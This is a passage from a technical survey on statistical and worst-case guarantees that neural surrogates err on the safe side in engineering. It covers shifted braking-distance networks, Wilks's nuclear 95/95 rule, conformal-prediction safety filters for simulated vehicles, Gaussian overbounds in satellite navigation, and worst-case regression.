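If the errors vary continuously, one can prove such a bound by imagining *n* shifts with true failure probabilities of exactly 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on up to 1. The sizes of these shifts are unknown but don't depend on the sample, so Bernstein's inequality applies to each. If each bound has a chance of at most δ/*n* of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The shift the engineer picked either has a failure probability below 1/*n* or is slightly smaller than one of the imagined shifts. That larger shift has no more observed failures than the engineer's, and its true failure probability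 is lower by at most 1/*n*, so its bound plus 1/*n* also covers the engineer's shift.

The drawback is that ln(*n*/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in the formula, which raises the logarithm from 20.7 to 32.8. With no observed underestimates, this rough argument gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, close to the 4 × 10⁻⁴ that Ducoffe reports. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) restates the theorem as a bound of (*C*/*n*) ln(*n*/δ) with *C* below 6. For the braking-distance data, *C* = 6 would give 1.1 × 10⁻³, so the reported figure implies a constant of about 2.2.

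### A simpler bound and the 59 runs of nuclear safety analysis

When the shift equals the largest calibration underestimate, an older, simpler argument gives a better bound. Let *t*(ε) be the shift at which the failure probability is exactly ε. The engineer's shift leaves a failure probability above ε only if it is smaller than *t*(ε), which means every calibration underestimate is also smaller than *t*(ε). This holds for one random case with probability 1 − ε, so it holds for all *n* with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the errors take only certain values and no shift gives exactly ε, the chance that the failure probability exceeds ε is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

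Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ = 10⁻⁹ with *n* = 181,000 gives ε = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about one input in 8,700. The bound for all shifts gives one in 2,500 from the same data at the same confidence. The same formula applies to a surrogate fixed in advance that passes *n* random tests, so choosing the shift this way does not weaken the bound.

A single freak case can determine the largest underestimate, so the engineer may prefer a smaller shift that leaves a few calibration cases uncovered. An engineer who decides beforehand to ignore the ten largest underestimates can still use an exact calculation, which gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Choosing how many to ignore after looking at the errors requires the bound for all shifts, because it holds for every choice.

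The statistician Samuel Wilks published the argument in the 1940s. Its best-known use is the 95/95 rule of nuclear safety analysis. To simulate an accident in which a reactor loses coolant, engineers need quantities they know only roughly, such as heat transfer rates. They run the simulation 59 times, drawing these quantities at random from agreed distributions each time, and take the highest temperature that the fuel's metal casing reaches in any run. Because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs stay at or below that temperature. With 58 runs, the chance of being wrong would be 0.051, just over the 0.05 limit. If they want to use the second-highest temperature, which depends less on one extreme run, they need 93 runs.

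The nuclear rule bounds the simulation's output without a surrogate. In both uses, the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but how it depends on ε and δ differs greatly between the two.

| Allowed failure probability ε | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 405 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,062 |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 30,000 | about 207,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | about 21 million |

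Raising the confidence from 95% to 1 − 10⁻⁹ takes only about seven times as many runs, but each tenfold reduction in the failure probability takes ten times as many.

Repeating the exercise until it gives a convenient answer breaks the guarantee. Analysts who do three sets of 59 runs and report the lowest of the three maximums may have a 14% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. The same happens if an engineer calibrates ten networks and keeps the one that needs the smallest shift. Dividing δ by ten corrects for this, and at a risk level of 10⁻⁹ it raises the bound only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

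The argument also works for corrections other than a constant, provided the engineer chooses the form beforehand and a single number controls it. For example, the engineer can multiply every prediction by the largest ratio of reference to surrogate in the calibration set. This gives a percentage margin like the 15% used for landings, but based on data, and adds less to short distances than to long ones.

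### Training a network that will be shifted

The network that is most accurate before a shift may not be the most accurate afterwards. Suppose two surrogates are each tested on 100 calibration cases. Surrogate A is exact in 99 cases and 10 metres too low in one. Surrogate B is 3 metres too high in half the cases and 3 metres too low in the other half. A has a mean squared error of 1 and B has 9, so A is better by the ordinary training criterion. But removing A's one underestimate requires a shift of 10 metres, which makes its other 99 predictions 10 metres too high and raises its mean squared error to 99. B needs a shift of only 3 metres, which raises its mean squared error to 18.

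If a surrogate's errors average zero, a shift of *t* raises its mean squared error by exactly *t*². The error after the shift therefore depends mostly on the single worst underestimate, which has little influence on an average over hundreds of thousands of cases. Weighting underestimates more heavily in that average would still rank A ahead of B, however large the weight, because B's 50 small underestimates together add more to it than A's single large one.

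Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta therefore add an estimate of the later shift to the training loss and call the result shifted mean squared error (SMSE). Reducing the network's worst underestimates can then lower the loss even if its typical error grows. A poor estimate of the shift during training reduces accuracy but doesn't affect the guarantee, because calibration uses separate data and makes no assumption about the training.

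### Results on braking distance

Ducoffe reports results for networks trained on 544,000 cases with three losses: ordinary squared error, an asymmetric squared error and SMSE.

| Training loss | Mean squared error before the shift | Underestimates before the shift | Mean squared error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.3 | 55% | 112 or 142 |
| Asymmetric squared error | 5.7 | 53% | 112 or 142 |
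| SMSE | not reported | not reported | 94 |

Ducoffe's slides label both 112 and 142 as results for the asymmetric loss, although one is presumably from ordinary squared error. Before the shift, the asymmetric loss barely changed the share of underestimates, much as the 2008 rule barely changed the share of late predictions in the earlier engine example.

After the shift, the estimated failure probability on the test set was at most 10⁻⁵, which means at most one underestimate in 181,000 cases. This is about what one should expect, because a new case's underestimate is equally likely to take any rank among those of the calibration cases, and so exceeds the largest of 181,000 with a probability of about one in 181,000 (conformal prediction relies on the same fact). The guaranteed bound of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is about 70 times that probability, mostly because the guarantee must hold with near-certainty.

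SMSE reduced the mean squared error after the shift by 16% compared with the better of the other two networks and by 34% compared with the worse. The gain is smaller after taking square roots, with a typical overshoot of 9.7 instead of 10.6 or 11.9. Without a shift, the ordinary network's typical error was 2.3, so the shift made predictions about four times less accurate even with the loss designed for it.

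The slides give no unit for the distances. If they are in metres, the overshoot is about 10 metres, which is less than 1% of a 1,500-metre landing. The 15% margin would add 225 metres to the same landing. An aircraft that uses the shifted network still needs that margin, however, because the shift does not cover the reference function's own errors.

The shift was small partly because the largest errors were not extreme. If the errors averaged about zero, the figures imply shifts of 10 to 12, or 4.3 to 5.1 times the typical error. If the errors followed a bell curve, the largest of 181,000 underestimates would be about 4.4 times the typical error. A reference function with sudden jumps could produce far larger errors, because an ordinary network smooths over the jumps.

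Ducoffe also offers notebooks that estimate landing distances from public data on the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft, so others can try the approach.

### When the dangerous inputs are rare

The failure probability is an average over all inputs, so the underestimates may be concentrated among the few that matter most. Suppose 1% of the calibration landings are on snow and the shifted surrogate has a guaranteed failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴. If every underestimate occurs on snow, the surrogate can underestimate on up to 4% of snowy landings without breaking the guarantee. An airline that flies mainly in a snowy region would then see an underestimation rate much closer to 4% than to 0.04%. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, also note that high-probability calibration methods assume the calibration and target data have the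 same distribution.

Engineers with a simulator can reduce this problem by running many more snowy landings and calibrating on those separately. But they have to know in advance which conditions matter, and each condition needs its own large sample.

Suppose only one landing in 10,000 would end in an overrun. A surrogate with ε = 4 × 10⁻⁴ could underestimate the distance in every one of these landings, since they would make up only a quarter of the permitted failures. To prove that the surrogate covers most of them, the engineer needs an ε well below 10⁻⁴ or a calibration set of such landings.

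Bousquet, who works at the French electricity company EDF, meets this problem when he uses shifted surrogates to estimate the probability that a system fails. His system fails when the reference function falls below a threshold, so the safe direction is down, and the shift lowers the surrogate by its largest overestimate. He argues that if the surrogate is wrong on at most a fraction *p* of inputs, where *p* is the true failure probability, then its estimate is higher than *p*. This does not follow, because the surrogate may be wrong on exactly the inputs where the system fails, and its estimate could then be zero. If the surrogate is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the true probability is at most the surrogate's estimate plus ε.

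His experiments are consistent with this. He trained small networks on an artificial function, with 50 training cases for each input, and learned the shift together with the weights. For a true failure probability of 0.1 and two inputs, the average estimate was 0.112, and 8% of the estimates were too low. For a true probability of 0.001 and four inputs (200 training cases), the average estimate was 0.0062, about six times the true value, yet 34% of the estimates were too low. Even 200 separate calibration cases would support a claim no stronger than ε = 1.5% at 95% confidence, which is 15 times the probability he wanted to estimate.

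Bousquet considers the sample sizes required by the theorem too large for industrial use. With *C* = 6, he calculates that it requires about 512 cases when both ε and δ are 0.1, and about 8,280 when both are 0.01. By Wilks's argument, 22 and 459 cases are enough, respectively. This largely answers his objection for moderate probabilities, but not for the very low ones in studies of severe accidents, where the number of runs still grows in proportion to 1/ε.

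He also describes another way to learn a shift, which only requires the surrogate's outputs to be conservative as a distribution. For every threshold, the surrogate must fall below it at least as often as the reference function does. It may err on the unsafe side for one input if errors on other inputs compensate. For a truss structure with ten inputs, the failure probability estimated from 100 runs was 0.1, while the true value was 0.05. Such a surrogate is suitable for estimating how often a design fails, but not how much runway a particular landing needs.

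### Shifting compared with a monotone network

Ducoffe presents the shifted network and the network of Gauffriau and colleagues as two ways to meet the same industrial need for fast surrogates that overestimate. The two networks' guarantees differ in almost every respect.

| | Shifted network | Monotone network with majoring points |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Underestimates with probability at most 4 × 10⁻⁴, at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ | Never underestimates on the domain |
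| Assumption about the reference function | None | Monotone |
| Assumption about use | Inputs come from the calibration distribution | Inputs lie in the domain |
| Effect of more inputs on the guarantee | None | Many more boxes, or a looser bound |
| Typical error, ordinary network → guaranteed network | 2.3 → 9.7 | 3.3 → 309.3 |

The last row overstates the advantage of shifting, because the data sets may differ and the monotone network has to be safe at every input, but the gap is still large. If the ordinary aircraft network, with its typical error of 3.3, had errors distributed like those of the braking-distance networks, a shift of about 15 would have covered its largest underestimate in 150,000 cases. The 300 that Gauffriau and colleagues added to their training values would then have been about 20 times what a probabilistic claim required.

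With many inputs, shifting may be the only practical option. For the network that predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads, even two values per load give an unmanageable number of boxes, but 181,000 calibration runs would give each stress the same bound on its failure probability as the braking distance. If each stress has its own shift, the engineer has to add the 81 failure probabilities to bound the chance that any stress is too low. A single multiplier for all 81 stresses, large enough to cover the worst calibration case, would keep that chance to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, provided the predicted stresses are positive.

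With few inputs and a monotone reference function, the comparison can go the other way. The artificial function in Bousquet's experiments is monotone once the signs of some inputs are reversed, so each run also settles the outcome for all smaller or all larger inputs. The volume of inputs left unsettled then limits the failure probability with certainty. With four inputs, the upper limit after 200 runs was about five times the true probability. The shifted networks with four inputs and a similar probability gave estimates that were six times too high on average but too low in a third of the trials. For another function with six inputs, however, the limit after 300 runs was 12 times the true value.

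An engineer can also use the two kinds of surrogate together. If the shifted network predicts a longer distance than the monotone one, the engineer can safely use the monotone prediction, because it never underestimates. If the shifted prediction is shorter, using it reduces the runway required, but the assurance that it isn't an underestimate for that landing is only probabilistic.

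## Learned safety filters corrected by conformal prediction

A controller that steers a car or a robot makes many decisions a second, and each one changes the state it faces next, whereas estimating a stopping distance does not change the runway. A safety filter lets the controller act until a learned value indicates that the state is becoming unsafe, then hands control to a cautious backup. If the filter overestimates this value, it intervenes too late, so the safe side is to underestimate it, as with the remaining life of an engine.

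In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) corrected learned values of this kind with conformal prediction. They tested the filters on a simulated car that has to overtake the vehicle ahead without hitting it, hitting an oncoming vehicle or leaving the road.

### What the filter learns

Ten numbers describe the positions and speeds of the three vehicles and the car's heading. The margin *h*(*x*) is ten times the car's smallest clearance from another vehicle or the edge of the road, and a margin of zero or less counts as failure. The ordinary controller holds the car near the middle of the road at a target speed and ignores the other vehicles. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, trains a backup policy to keep the margin positive.

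The reference function *V*\*(*x*) is the value that the backup policy actually achieves when it takes over in state *x*. One can compute it by simulating the drive and working backwards from the end:

*V*\*(*x*) = (1 − γ)*h*(*x*) + γ · min{*h*(*x*), *V*\*(*x*′)},

where *x*′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If γ were exactly 1, *V*\* would be the smallest margin on the whole path. The surrogate *V*(*x*) is a network that predicts *V*\*(*x*) without a simulation.

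Because of the discount, *V*\* can be positive even when the car is about to fail. Suppose γ is 0.98, the margin is 1 now, and the car fails at the next step with a margin of −0.01. Then *V*\* is 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.01, or about +0.01. Even a perfect lower bound on *V*\* can therefore miss some failures.

### One-sided conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction corrects the surrogate with a calibration set of *n* states that played no part in training:

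1. For each calibration state, compute the score max(0, *V*(*x*) − *V*\*(*x*)). It equals the overestimate if there is one and zero otherwise, because underestimates are harmless here.
2. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a permitted failure rate α and take the score at rank *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*.
4. For a new state, use *V*(*x*) − *q* as the lower bound.

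Suppose nine calibration states give the scores 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0, and α is 0.2. The rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so *q* is 0.9. Before each action, the filter predicts the state the ordinary controller would take the car to. If the surrogate returns 1.5 there, the lower bound is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 and the controller may proceed. If it returns 0.7, the bound is −0.2 and the backup takes over.

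With too few calibration states, the rank is *n* + 1 and no finite correction exists. For α = 0.01, the engineer needs at least 99 states.

### Why the coverage claim holds

The claim is that, for a new state, the lower bound is at or below *V*\* with probability at least 1 − α. The claim requires the *n* calibration states and the new state to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

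We can rank the new state's unknown score together with the *n* calibration scores, breaking ties at random. Since the order of the states carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. If its rank is *k* or lower, at most *k* − 1 calibration scores rank below it, so it is at most *q*, the *k*-th smallest calibration score. The surrogate then overestimates by at most *q*, so *V*(*x*) − *q* is at or below *V*\*(*x*). The probability of this is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of *k*.

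As with the shifted braking-distance network, the reference function and the surrogate can have any shape. But if the engineer had trained the surrogate on the calibration states, those states would tend to have smaller scores than the new state, and the new state's score would no longer be equally likely to take each rank.

### How much the coverage varies

With *n* = 999 and α = 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so nine calibration scores rank above the correction. Coverage is 99% on average over both calibration sets and new states, but any particular calibration set may give more or less.

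If the scores have no ties, the coverage from a calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*, here 990 and 10. Its mean is 99% and its standard deviation is about 0.31 percentage points. Roughly 46% of calibration sets therefore give coverage below 99%, and about 7% give coverage below 98.5%.

An engineer who wants 99% coverage from nearly every calibration set, as Wilks's rule provides, can use a higher rank. Rank 995 gives at least 99% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets. The higher rank makes the correction larger, so the filter intervenes earlier.

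### The highway experiments

Tabbara and colleagues trained five surrogates, each with its own backup policy, from different random initial weights. They calibrated each on 10,000 states, drawing one at random from each of 10,000 simulated drives to avoid including neighbouring moments of the same drive. With α = 0.06, the correction is the score at rank 9,401. They then ran 50 drives with each filter.

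| Controller | Correction *q* | Drives with a violation, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | | 23 |
| Filter 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Filter 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Filter 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Filter 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Filter 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Ensemble, choosing a backup at every step | | 2 |
| Ensemble, keeping one backup per intervention | | 3 |

Every filter reduced violations, but the larger its correction, the less it reduced them. Tabbara and colleagues attribute filter 2's violations to excessive caution. With a large correction, the backup policy takes over while the other vehicles are still far away, in states it rarely met in training. Another explanation is that poor training left filter 2 with both inaccurate values and a poor backup policy. Filter 2 also stood out at the other values of α they tried, which fits this explanation better. Either way, lowering the bound makes the filter intervene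 sooner but does not improve the backup policy's driving.

Nor did violations fall steadily as α decreased. With only 50 drives per setting, chance could hide a modest trend.

The ensemble leaves the ordinary controller in charge if the highest of the five lower bounds is positive, because each bound concerns a different backup policy and one good backup is enough. But choosing the highest bound makes it more likely that the selected bound is too high. Each bound may be too high with a probability of 6%, so the chance that at least one is too high can reach 30%. Setting α to 1.2% for each member would limit that chance to 6%, but would require larger corrections.

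Tabbara and colleagues write that the full ensemble matched its best member, but the ensemble had two violations and filter 3 had only one. A difference of one drive in 50 means little. The clearer finding is that including filter 2 did not ruin the ensemble.

### Coverage on average and coverage at each input

Like the guarantee for the shifted network, this one holds only on average over inputs. If 1% of landings are on icy runways, a stopping-distance bound with 99% coverage can fail on every one of them. The calibration set will contain some icy landings, but their large errors may all fall in the top 1% of errors, which the method discards.

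Separate calibration on icy landings helps, but the engineer has to name that condition. A bound with 99% coverage at each individual input would protect every condition without being told what they are. Without further assumptions, no method can provide a useful bound of this kind. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites Lei and Wasserman (2014) and Barber and colleagues (2021) for this result.

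The reason is easiest to see for a lower bound on a continuous range of inputs. Suppose a method has 99% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution. Around any input *x* there is a region so small that it almost certainly contains no calibration points. A second distribution could differ from the first only inside this region, where the true value is minus one million. Under the second distribution, the method must return minus one million or less at *x* at least 99% of the time. But the calibration set would almost always be the same under both distributions, so the method must return such a bound almost as often under the first. The same argument works for any number in place of a million, so the bound at *x* is minus infinity about 99% of the time, and a filter that used it would hardly ever let the controller act.

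For a deterministic simulation, this is the earlier problem of a spike between the samples. Monotonicity solves it by ruling out the second world.

### A filter that changes the states it meets

For landings, future inputs may resemble past ones, but a safety filter alters its own inputs. Tabbara and colleagues collected their calibration states with an uncorrected filter, which intervened when *V* fell to zero. The corrected filter intervenes at *q* instead, so it encounters different states. Collecting new states with the corrected filter would give a new *q*, which would change the states again. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate exchangeability.

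Successive states within a drive are also not exchangeable, because the car's position at one moment largely determines its position at the next. Even if each state has 94% coverage, a drive of 200 steps may include an average of 12 steps at which the bound is too high. The 94% is therefore not the probability of a safe drive, although most of these errors may be harmless because the bound matters only when it is near zero.

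Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage that treats a whole drive as one case. They run the finished filter from *N* independent starting states and count the *k* drives that fail. Independent drives with an unchanged filter are exchangeable, even if moments within each drive are strongly dependent. They conclude that the probability of a safe drive follows a Beta distribution with parameters *N* − *k* and *k* + 1.

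Their proof sets α from the observed number of failures, whereas the conformal argument requires the engineer to fix α beforehand. The low percentiles of the distribution are still valid confidence limits, because they agree with the exact binomial calculation for a fixed filter. The ensemble failed in two of 50 drives, so the probability of a safe drive is at least 88% with 95% confidence, provided nobody used those drives to choose the filter.

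### Giving old data less weight

An engineer can give old cases less weight instead of restarting the calibration whenever conditions change. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) does this for a 38-gram drone that flies between obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A network learns during the flight how the wind changes the drone's motion, and weighted conformal prediction bounds the network's error.

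A case that is *j* steps old gets the weight ρʲ, with ρ below 1. The new case gets the weight 1, and its error is treated as infinite because it is still unknown. The correction is the smallest error for which the cases with errors no larger than it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. If ρ is 0.99, the weights of all past cases add up to less than 99, so the new case always has more than 1% of the total. A 99% bound is then infinite however long the drone has been flying. Higher coverage requires slower forgetting, with ρ closer to 1, to keep the bound finite.

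Pan and colleagues state that the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, but this cannot hold for every kind of change. If a sudden gust makes the next error larger than all previous ones, any finite correction taken from those errors will be too small. Weighting helps when conditions drift slowly, because recent cases then resemble the next one. The safety guarantee also assumes that the drone's dynamics and path are smooth.

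### Adjusting the correction after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, gives up the probability for each step and controls the long-run share of misses instead. After each prediction, the method observes whether the bound held and updates the failure rate α*ₜ* that it uses to choose the next correction:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + λ(α − miss*ₜ*),

where miss*ₜ* is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held. With a target α of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05, each miss lowers α*ₜ* by 0.04, which enlarges the correction, and each success raises it by 0.01.

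Adding up the updates over *T* steps shows that the share of misses equals α + (α₁ − α*_T*₊₁)/(λ*T*). The rate can't fall far below zero, because the correction then becomes infinite, misses stop and the rate rises again. If the rate starts at 0.2, the share of misses is at most 0.2 + 5/*T*, or 20.8% after 600 steps. This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even when the filter changes its own inputs. But it doesn't limit when the misses occur, and the roughly 125 misses allowed in 600 steps may include every moment when the car is beside an obstacle.

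*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) compares a filter built on this rule with one that intervenes at a fixed threshold. In the first test, a simulated car steered around two obstacles using overhead images. When its speed and steering were randomly disturbed, the adaptive filter averaged 2.4 unsafe steps in runs of about 600 steps, compared with 3.4 for the fixed filter. In a harder simulation with movable obstacles and runs of 1,000 steps, the adaptive filter with α = 0.1 reduced the average from 140 to 20. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with the adaptive filter, 1.16 with the fixed filter and 5.9 with no filter, so most of the drop in performance came from using a filter at all.

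However, Huriot and colleagues count a step as unsafe when the learned value is too low, not when the car hits something. Their correction also relies on the surrogate, because the true value can't be observed while the car is driving. It compares the surrogate's prediction at one step with a target computed partly from the same surrogate at the next step. If the surrogate is consistently wrong, the prediction and the target agree, and the filter records no miss.

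Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, produced such a failure with a slippery zone that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The score used by Huriot and colleagues stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead measure how far the car's next camera image departs from a learned world model's prediction, and this error rose sharply in the slippery zone. Their filter uses the lowest learned value among all states within a certain distance of the prediction. The distance grows with recent errors, and in the test the filter intervened in time.

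Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin. When they fed the filters delayed camera images, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing throws as theirs. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the prediction error exceeds the allowed distance on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/*T* of steps. The guarantee assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and they note that filtering can violate this if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

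### Adding several bounds

Many safety calculations add quantities that come from different models. A car's stopping distance, for example, is the distance it covers before the driver reacts plus the braking distance. If one surrogate never underestimates the reaction distance and another never underestimates the braking distance, the sum of their estimates never underestimates the stopping distance.

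Two bounds that each have 95% coverage are guaranteed to hold together on only 90% of inputs, because each may fail on a different 5%. When one bound fails, the other may overshoot by enough that their sum is still a valid bound, but the guarantee can't rely on that. With ten such bounds, the joint guarantee falls to 50%.

The usual remedy is to divide the permitted failure rate among the bounds. For a sum of ten quantities to be safe 99.9% of the time, each bound needs 99.99% coverage. Conformal prediction then requires at least 9,999 calibration cases for each quantity, and its correction is close to the largest error among them.

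The resulting sum is also very loose if the errors are independent, because all ten are rarely extreme at once. Suppose each error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Ten separate bounds of 99.99% allow 3.72σ each, or 37.2σ together. But the sum of the errors follows a bell curve with standard deviation √10·σ, so a limit of 9.8σ covers it 99.9% of the time. An allowance that is valid everywhere has the same weakness, since the worst-case overshoots add up in full.

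### Gaussian overbounds

Satellite navigation for aircraft has to bound sums of this kind, because errors from several satellites and causes combine into one position error. Real errors seldom follow a Gaussian (bell curve) exactly, so engineers replace each error distribution with an overbound, a Gaussian that has at least as much probability in the dangerous tail.

When an error is dangerous if it is too low, the Gaussian must put at least as much probability below every value as the true distribution does. If we pair the outcomes of the two distributions percentile by percentile, then the Gaussian outcome is never above the true one. When several independent errors are paired this way, the sum of the Gaussian outcomes is never above the sum of the true ones, so the sum of the Gaussians overbounds the total error. Its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the individual variances.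 A second Gaussian covers errors that are too high.

The 99.9% limit of 9.8σ for the sum assumes that the ten errors are independent. If they have a common cause and rise and fall together, the limit is 30.9σ. The 37.2σ from separate bounds would still be safe.

Classical overbounds use one Gaussian for all conditions, so it must be wide enough for the worst ones. Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to set the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation from the context, such as a satellite's elevation and signal strength. Their loss estimates about 100 quantiles of the error, requires the Gaussian to lie on the safe side of each, and penalises its distance from them to keep the bound tight. They trained five networks and used the most cautious one for each tail, which is the opposite of the rule used for the highway ensemble.

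They first tested the loss on an artificial distribution with three peaks and no context. The table gives the limits that should leave at most 0.1% of errors on each side.

| Method | One error | Mean of ten errors |
|---|---|---|
| True limits | −7.9 to 16.0 | −4.2 to 5.1 |
| Learned overbound | −11.1 to 17.5 | −5.2 to 7.9 |
| Two-step overbound, an older method | −11.8 to 19.0 | −7.1 to 8.9 |

On real data, the benefit depended on how much the context explained. For satellite signals that bounce off buildings, the learned limits for one error were 83% closer together than those of the two-step method, which ignored the context. For delays in the upper atmosphere, they were about 70% closer together than those of an existing method that already used some context. For delays in the lower atmosphere, where the study lists no context inputs, the gain was only about 4%.

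The guarantee applies to a finite grid of quantile levels, the lowest about 1%. Liu and colleagues prove that it extends to the levels in between if the true distribution is continuous, its quantiles do not change too steeply, and the overbound has enough slack on a fine enough grid. But the limits in the table concern the most extreme 0.1%, well beyond the last grid level, where safety depends on the Gaussian's shape and on tests.

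The guarantee also requires the network's estimated quantiles to be on the safe side of the true ones in every context. By the impossibility result, no finite dataset can ensure this without assumptions. A small change in training can decide whether the estimates are safe. On the artificial distribution, Liu and colleagues lowered every target quantile level by 0.2% as a precaution. Without this step, the upper limit for a single error would have been 15.7, below the true limit of 16.0.

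## Trained networks checked over the whole input range

The shifted braking-distance network takes its correction from its errors on a finite set of inputs, so it may still underestimate on other inputs. Adding the largest underestimate over the whole domain to every prediction would prevent this, and the engineer would not have to force the network to be monotone. However, the largest underestimate is hard to find.

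### Training on the worst inputs

Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, trains a surrogate to minimise its worst-case error instead of its average error. He starts with some inputs at which he has run the reference function, then repeats three steps:

1. Train the surrogate to make its largest error on the current data as small as possible.
2. Search the whole domain for the input where the surrogate and the reference function differ most.
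3. Add that input and its reference value to the data.

The loop ends when the largest error found falls below a target or the budget runs out. Adding a point can make the surrogate worse elsewhere, so the worst-case error doesn't always fall from one round to the next. The algorithm therefore returns the best surrogate from all rounds.

Gradient methods handle a maximum poorly, since it has kinks and depends on one data point at a time. Bemporad replaces it with a smooth approximation,

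(1/*γ*) ln Σ (exp(*γe*ₖ) + exp(−*γe*ₖ)),

where *e*ₖ is the error at data point *k*. The larger *γ* is, the more the largest error dominates the sum. With *γ* = 10, his usual setting, an error of 1 contributes about 150 times as much as an error of 0.5. For errors of 0.06 and 0.03 the contributions are nearly equal, and the loss behaves almost like squared error.

In one experiment, the reference function was a controller that solves an optimisation problem over the next 20 time steps before issuing each command. It has four inputs, and the command may change by at most 0.5 per step. The surrogate was a network with layers of 20 and 10 units.

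| Training inputs | Loss | Largest error found | Mean squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 spread out, then 1,000 worst ones | smooth maximum | 0.065 | 0.00029 | 2,233 s |
| 100,000 random | squared error | 0.399 | 0.00062 | 70 s |
| 100,000 random | smooth maximum | 0.398 | 0.00053 | 79 s |

An error of 0.4 is 80% of the largest change the controller may make in one step. Changing only the loss hardly reduced this error. Adding the worst inputs to the training data reduced it by a factor of six, with 2% as many training inputs. However, the algorithm retrained that surrogate after every new point and took about 30 times as long. The surrogate's mean squared error was also lower, which suggests that some of the improvement came from longer training.

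### From the largest error to a one-sided bound

For a stopping distance, only underestimates matter. Bemporad's one-sided bound is

*e*\* = the maximum of *f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*) over all *x* in *D*, or zero if *g* never falls below *f*.

The raised surrogate *g* + *e*\* never underestimates. This is the same shift as for the braking-distance network, except that the maximum is taken over the whole domain instead of a calibration set.

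A constant shift is wasteful if the surrogate is inaccurate in only a few places. Bemporad therefore trains a second network, the envelope *ε*(*x*), to estimate how large the error may be at each input. Training makes the envelope cover the errors in the data as tightly as possible, but it may be too low elsewhere. A second search over the domain finds the scaling factor that corrects this:

*κ* = the maximum of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))/*ε*(*x*) over all *x* in *D*, or zero if *g* never falls below *f*.

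By this definition, *g*(*x*) + *κε*(*x*) is at or above *f*(*x*) everywhere. At each input, the engineer can add either *κε*(*x*) or *e*\*, whichever is smaller. Suppose a surrogate falls short by up to 2 metres at low speeds and 20 metres at high speeds, while the envelope is 1 metre at low speeds and 16 metres at high speeds. The ratios of shortfall to envelope are 2 and 1.25, so *κ* is 2. The correction is then 2 metres at low speeds and 20 metres at high speeds, where *e*\* is smaller than *κε*(*x*), which is 32 metres.

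Bemporad likens this to conformal prediction, which would compute the scaling factor from a calibration set. It would also discard the most extreme ratios, up to the permitted failure rate, whereas *κ* must cover all of them.

A decision that depends only on whether a value is above or below a limit may need a smaller correction. Suppose a runway is 1,500 metres long and a surrogate underestimates some short landings by 40 metres. These errors do no harm if the predicted and true distances are both far below 1,500 metres. Bemporad's method searches only the landings whose true distance exceeds the limit and finds the lowest prediction. If that is 1,496 metres, raising every prediction by slightly more than 4 metres is enough to reject every landing that is too long. This correction is valid only for a 1,500-metre runway.

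### The search has to be exact

If the search misses the worst input, the shift is too small and the surrogate still underestimates there. Bemporad searches with DIRECT, an algorithm that divides the domain into smaller and smaller boxes and concentrates on the promising ones. He proves that if *f* and *g* both have Lipschitz constants, the search eventually comes within any chosen tolerance of the true maximum. The proof doesn't give the number of evaluations this takes, and he stopped each search after at most 2,000.

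In the controller experiment, the four inputs have ranges of 6, 6, 2 and 5, so 2,000 evenly spread evaluations would be about 0.65 apart, and some points in the input range would be about 0.65 from the nearest evaluation. If the error could change by as much as 1 per unit of distance, the true worst-case error could be as high as 0.065 + 0.65, or about 0.7. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.01 would take about 36 billion evaluations. DIRECT may well find the maximum much sooner, but the engineer could not tell that it had. Strictly, then, the largest error found, 0.065, is not a proven bound. Bemporad acknowledges that the guarantee depends on finding the true maximum and that this may limit the method to problems with few inputs.

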